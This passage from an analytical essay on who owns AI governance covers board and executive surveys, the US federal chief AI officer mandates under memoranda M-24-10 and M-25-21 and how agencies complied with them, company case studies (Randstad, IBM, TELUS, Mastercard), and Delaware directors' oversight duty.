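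The board software company Diligent found that 22% of public company directors said their boards had adopted formal policies on AI governance or oversight, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Risk, Return High Among Corporate Board Priorities*. That is 14 percentage points below NACD's figure for frameworks. Boards could have different standards for policies and frameworks, or the survey samples could differ.

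Joining separate surveys into a trend is just as risky. Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (2026) reports on 772 board members and executives. Its 26% may not show a rise from Deloitte's 17% a year earlier, because different firms recruited the two groups. Protiviti, a consulting firm, also reports that organisations whose boards discuss AI regularly get significantly higher returns from it. The higher returns could be prompting the discussions, since a board is likely to ask for regular updates on a project that is making money.

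Comparing surveys by the same organisation is a better way to track change. EqualAI does this when it notes that the share of NACD respondents whose boards set aside time for AI rose from 28% in 2023 to 62% in 2025. The next edition, NACD's *2026 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey*, is less useful for this. It had 192 respondents and concentrated on strategy, risk and staffing. Fewer than half of boards had reviewed how AI and related workforce changes would affect their talent strategy. In 2025, 53% of public company boards had asked management how AI could affect future workforce needs. Asking management a question takes much less work than reviewing a strategy, so the lower 2026 figure does not mean boards have lost interest.

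### The answer depends on who is asked

BSI's *The rise of AI accountability* (July 2026) draws together research by several organisations. BSI's own 2025 survey covered more than 850 business leaders in eight countries. Only 24% said they had an AI governance programme, whereas 77% of IAPP's respondents said their organisations were working on AI governance. Both figures can be true, because "working on" it could mean having a single draft policy, and members of a professional association for governance staff are likely to work at organisations that employ such staff.

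BSI largely agrees with Singh's statement in the IAPP report. It finds little evidence that any one model consistently outperforms the others or is best at preventing failures. The models are a chief AI officer, broader responsibilities for an existing executive, a council and ownership by business units. BSI still says that a named person in control brings clarity and direction. That is plausible, but BSI does not compare companies with and without such a person, and it sells training in the AI management standard it recommends.

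In the BSI survey, 31% of chief executives said they were primarily responsible for AI strategy, investment and risk. The research firm Gartner surveyed 504 data and analytics leaders in late 2024, and Channel Post MEA's *70% of CDAOs Primarily Responsible For Drafting AI Strategy* reports that 70% of chief data and analytics officers had primary responsibility for AI strategy and how the organisation runs it. The results differ partly because BSI asked about investment and risk as well as strategy, and IAPP asked about governance. But people also tend to overstate their own part in shared work. A more reliable survey would ask the chief executive, the data chief and the head of privacy at each company the same question, and count how often they named the same person.

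Company disclosures avoid some of these problems because outsiders can check them. Wenger (2026), in *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses*, examined the S&P 100, a group of very large American companies, for the shareholder advice firm Glass Lewis. Just over half disclosed that the board or one of its committees oversaw AI, and fewer than a third disclosed both this oversight and a formal AI policy. Disclosure is probably less common among other companies, most of which have less money and fewer lawyers. Disclosures can also misrepresent how much oversight takes place, since a company can add AI to a committee's charter without the committee ever discussing it, and a board that questions management closely may publish nothing.

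## What government practice, company cases and the law show

The US federal government has run the largest trial of a compulsory chief AI officer. In 2024, almost every federal agency had to appoint one within the same 60 days. Companies choose their own arrangements, which makes surveys of them hard to interpret.

### The chief AI officer by order

*Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), a memorandum known as M-24-10, required each agency head to designate a chief AI officer. Shalanda Young issued it as director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies spend and manage.

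Singh described what such an officer should know. Young also listed 21 duties for the officer. These included advising the head of the agency, keeping an inventory of its AI uses, removing barriers to using AI, arguing publicly for AI's benefits, checking how well systems performed and making sure the agency followed the rules on risk. These duties can conflict, since an officer who wants to show that the agency is adopting AI has a reason to be lenient with a risky system.

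At 24 major departments and agencies, the chief AI officer had to hold a senior executive rank. Each also needed an AI governance board, with the deputy secretary (the second in command) as chair and the chief AI officer as vice-chair. The board had to meet at least twice a year and include officials responsible for IT, security, privacy, civil rights, budget and law. Although it is called a board, it corresponds to a company's AI governance committee, because its members run the agency.

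The officer had some real power. Young listed uses of AI that agencies had to presume would affect people's rights or safety, and only the chief AI officer could decide that a listed use did not. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to apply minimum safeguards to such systems or stop using them.

The Trump administration replaced the memorandum in April 2025 but kept most of its structure. Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, known as M-25-21, retained the chief AI officers, the governance boards and the inventories. Agencies must still test "high-impact" systems before using them, and must stop using any that do not comply. In Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025), the continuity is "more striking than the change". (Brookings counts the public disclosure of waivers as new, but Young had already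 required it.)

The changes mostly move decisions to lower-ranking officials. Vought dropped the rule that governance boards meet twice a year, and lowered the minimum rank for chief AI officers at smaller agencies by one grade. Officials other than the chief AI officer may now decide that a use on the presumed list is not high-impact, as long as they notify the chief AI officer in writing, who can overrule them later. Agencies must let officials "at the lowest appropriate level" accept the risk of an AI use, preferably those responsible for the results of the programme it serves.

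Vought provides two checks on officials who might accept too much risk. The chief AI officer must arrange an independent review of each high-impact use before anyone accepts its risk. Only the chief AI officer can waive a safeguard, and the officer can revoke the waiver at any time. Agencies must also have a plan to stop using a high-impact system when it performs badly. The invented hospital had no such plan when its chatbot's errors rose.

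The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes the new chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates, rather than overseeing layers of bureaucracy". This exaggerates how much the role has changed, because Young had also told them to advocate for AI and Vought still makes them oversee compliance. But the emphasis has changed, and that may affect which duty an overworked officer neglects. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, warn that the focus on faster adoption may produce uneven results across agencies.

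### How agencies carried it out

In the Stanford-led study *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025) checked how far agencies had complied with the first memorandum. They searched material that was public on 20 October 2024 for a named chief AI officer at each of 266 agencies, interviewed some of the officers anonymously and examined budget requests. They also scored agencies' compliance plans on 18 criteria, which they derived from wording that several agencies had copied from OMB's template.

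Only 80 of the 266 agencies (30%) had published an officer's name. Many of the rest were bureaus inside larger departments, and it was unclear whether each bureau needed its own officer. Of the 35 largest or most important agencies, 33 had named one.

Of the 80 officers, 71 (89%) already held another senior post, such as chief information officer or chief data officer. Some told the researchers that this was practical because the deadline was short, money was scarce and insiders already knew the agency's systems. Officers at larger agencies saw the benefits of a full-time post, since inquiries from Congress, oversight bodies and the press took up so much time. A small agency might not have enough work for a full-time officer.

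These officers had the explicit mandate recommended in the ITWeb piece, but often little else. About 65% of agencies made no specific request for AI funding in their 2025 budgets. Excluding the Defense Department, which requested $435 million, those that did asked for an average of $270,000 to support the chief AI officer's work, enough for perhaps one or two specialists. Many officers would also lack the expertise in data science and core AI that Singh wanted. Wang and colleagues found that only a minority had worked in AI-focused roles outside government. One interviewee thought the council where the officers meet knew too little about AI.

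The record on compliance plans was better. All 24 major agencies published one, 19 of them on time. Six of 11 other large agencies also did, counting written statements that an agency used no AI. The total was 30 of 35, or 86%, whereas only 12% of agencies had published the plans that a 2019 order required. The two percentages are only loosely comparable, because the earlier plans concerned the regulation of AI and came from a different group of agencies.

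The plans lacked detail. Of the 42 agencies that published a full plan, 37 mentioned an internal governance body and 32 said what it was meant to achieve, but only 14 explained how it would do so. Twenty-five had guidance on generative AI, and nine described how their safeguards worked. A central government order evidently gets officials named and committees set up within months, but working procedures take longer. A study of published documents cannot show whether any of these measures prevented harm.

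The second round went worse. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) counted about 20 plans after the deadline of 30 September 2025, and found neither a plan nor the newly required AI strategy for nine of the major agencies. Two of the nine, NASA and the Justice Department, mentioned the government shutdown in their replies, so some documents may just have been late. The website that had listed all the chief AI officers no longer did. No agency reported waiving a safeguard, but this is weak evidence of good behaviour because agencies had until April 2026 to put the safeguards in place.

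Some federal officials still hold more than one technology post, so a single resignation can leave multiple posts empty. GovCIO Media & Research's *Why Federal Tech Leaders Are Wearing Many Hats* found overlapping posts at at least 11 of the 15 cabinet-level agencies, though it covers all chief technology roles, not only AI. The federal chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, was also a chief AI officer. In July, DiMolfetta (2026) reported his coming departure in *Greg Barbaccia to leave federal CIO role at end of August*.

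The federal trial has no control group, because every agency received the order at once. Agencies also have no equivalent of a board of directors. Congress and the inspectors general oversee them, but do not appoint an agency's chief executive or approve its strategy as directors would. The trial therefore provides evidence about Singh's views on executives, but almost none about boards.

### Who decides at four companies

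The case studies in the IAPP report describe companies that built their arrangements without such an order.

| Company | Who leads | Who reviews or decides | What goes further up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randstad (recruitment) | Legal and data protection department | AI steering committee | Key decisions, uses that cross borders, changes to AI policy |
| IBM (technology) | Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology | AI Ethics Board | Not specified |
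| TELUS (telecommunications) | Data & Trust Office | Responsible AI Squad, which meets monthly to assess new uses | Not specified |
| Mastercard (payments) | Team drawn from privacy and data strategy | AI and Data Council of senior leaders | Any use that may be high-risk |

All four involve engineers, but none puts them in charge. This is consistent with Singh's argument about shared judgement, though the reasons were partly historical. Randstad's lawyers noticed the legal problems of machine learning in 2018 and brought in the IT department. Later the chief technology officer left, and the programme drifted from IT towards privacy and compliance. IBM extended an office it had used to manage European privacy law.

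TELUS spreads AI governance work most widely. Executives appoint "data stewards" in each part of the business, who help their colleagues submit assessments of AI uses. Any employee can join a group that tries to break AI systems before release. This is a practical way to address Singh's worry that testers from one background will miss the same faults. But IAPP does not say who at TELUS can refuse a launch when the testers find a problem.

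Mastercard has the clearest process for escalating AI projects to senior executives. Its core team screens projects and refers any that are potentially high-risk to the council, co-chaired by the chief privacy officer and the chief AI and data officer. IAPP writes that the team and the council "advise" departments on reducing risk, which leaves open whether they can stop a department that ignores their advice. At Boston Consulting Group, whose partners argued that the whole C-suite should own AI governance, a chief AI ethics officer and a council of senior executives oversee the process. Each project's executive sponsor can track its risks in a shared tool.

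IAPP does not describe what any of these companies tells its directors. IBM's AI Ethics Board and Randstad's Data Ethics Advisory Board are internal or advisory bodies, not boards of directors. The companies supplied the case studies themselves, and none covers a system that went wrong, so the studies are better evidence of how companies organise AI governance than of how well it works.

In a review of 2025 on its website, Credo AI wrote that AI governance decisions "increasingly involved" chief information, data and technology officers, risk leaders and board committees. The company sees many of these decisions through its sales, but only in its own market. It does not say how many committees were involved or what they did, so their involvement could have meant approving a large software budget or questioning executives about a faulty model.

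According to the same review, Credo AI expanded its advisory services in 2025 to help customers settle who owns AI risk, when to refer a problem to someone more senior, and what evidence executives and boards need. Singh's 2021 article and Davos post leave these questions open.

### The oversight duty in Delaware

Most large American public companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts largely determine when directors are liable for failing to oversee a company. The modern duty comes from *Caremark* (1996), in which shareholders sued the directors of a health care company that had paid about $250 million after accusations that it rewarded doctors for referring patients. Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement and wrote that directors must try in good faith to have a system that gives them the information they need, including whether the company is obeying the law. He also called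 this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

Delaware's Supreme Court confirmed the test in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors breach the duty if they make no real attempt to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and consciously ignore its reports. Either way, shareholders must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Carelessness is not enough, and Delaware lets companies exempt directors from paying damages for it.

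The claim belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to bring it. Shareholders who want to sue on the company's behalf must first give detailed reasons to think that the directors could not make that decision fairly. They usually have to do this before they can question anyone under oath, so they rely heavily on minutes and other board papers.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a plaintiff got past this stage. Three people had died after eating listeria-contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries. According to the complaint, the board had no committee on food safety, no regular time for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report on it, and warnings that reached managers never got to the directors. The company answered that it had followed food regulations and that managers discussed operations with the board. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead because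 food safety was "mission critical" to a company that made only ice cream.

In January 2023 Vice Chancellor Travis Laster extended the duty of oversight to officers in a case about McDonald's. Shareholders accused David Fairhurst, its global head of human resources, of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. Laster ruled that officers must watch for serious problems in their own area and report them upwards, while a chief executive's duty covers the whole company. But the suit failed in March, when Laster found that the directors had responded to the warnings and dismissed the claims against them. Because the board was then free to decide whether to sue Fairhurst, the shareholders could not sue him in its place.

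The SolarWinds case may be the closest of these disputes to AI. Russian hackers used the software company's product to reach thousands of its customers, and shareholders alleged that the board had not discussed cyber security for more than two years before the attack. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case in 2022. A committee was responsible for cyber security, and the court held that poor reporting is not the same as bad faith. It also stressed that the directors had not let the company break the law. Delaware judges have been reluctant to punish directors for misjudging an ordinary business risk.

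None of these cases was about AI, so applying them to it takes some inference. Suppose a Delaware lender uses one AI model to decide every loan application. The model is as central to this lender as food safety was to Blue Bell, and discrimination in lending is illegal. If the directors never arranged to receive reports about the model, their position would be much like that of Blue Bell's board. If they received reports showing that the model illegally rejected qualified applicants from one group, and knowingly did nothing, they would be exposed on the other ground. They would probably be safe if the reports were regular but of poor quality, or if the model obeyed the law but lost heavily on bad loans.

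The officers' duty could matter in the case of the hospital chatbot. If the hospital belonged to a Delaware company and its managers reported only the misleading quarterly average, its directors could say that they had a reporting system and saw no warning in it. An executive who knew that patients were in danger and deliberately kept this from the board would have a much weaker defence.

Shareholders can also vote against directors without proving bad faith. Glass Lewis added AI oversight to its American voting guidelines for 2025. Like the courts, it would generally act on this ground only after poor oversight or management of AI had caused material harm to shareholders. It would then look at which directors were responsible and might recommend voting against them.

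### Three meanings of ownership

Owning AI governance can mean operating a particular system, answering for AI as an executive, or overseeing the executives as a director. The strength of Singh's position depends on the meaning.

The operating owner is the official who runs a benefits programme and accepts the risk of its chatbot, or the hospital's director of patient services. Singh's proposal that every agent have a named human owner fits this role, and M-25-21 comes close to it by having the people who answer for results accept the risk. But the memorandum also calls for an independent reviewer when the stakes are high. Singh's Davos post gives the owner records, monitoring and circuit breakers, which help after launch but are a poor substitute for someone who can tell the owner beforehand that the system is not ready.

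Her case is strongest on executive ownership. Federal agencies and the companies in the IAPP report all gave senior people or dedicated offices responsibility for AI across departments, as she recommends. The federal record also shows that a title guarantees little when its holder has another full-time job and almost no budget. The McDonald's ruling supports her on grounds she does not use. Under Delaware law, officers have a duty to oversee their own areas and to report bad news upwards, so Silverman and Singh's advice that top executives should oversee AI governance as well as manage it looks less odd there.

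The law requires directors to make a good-faith effort to make sure that information about the company's central risks reaches them. This is less than ownership but more than Singh has described. The law does not require an AI committee, a chief AI officer or an error limit set by the board. Singh warns that people cannot govern what they do not use or understand. That would be a higher standard than the courts set, because Delaware protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers and experts. A director of the lending company could meet the legal standard without having used the model, provided that someone who understood it reported to the board and the directors acted on those reports.
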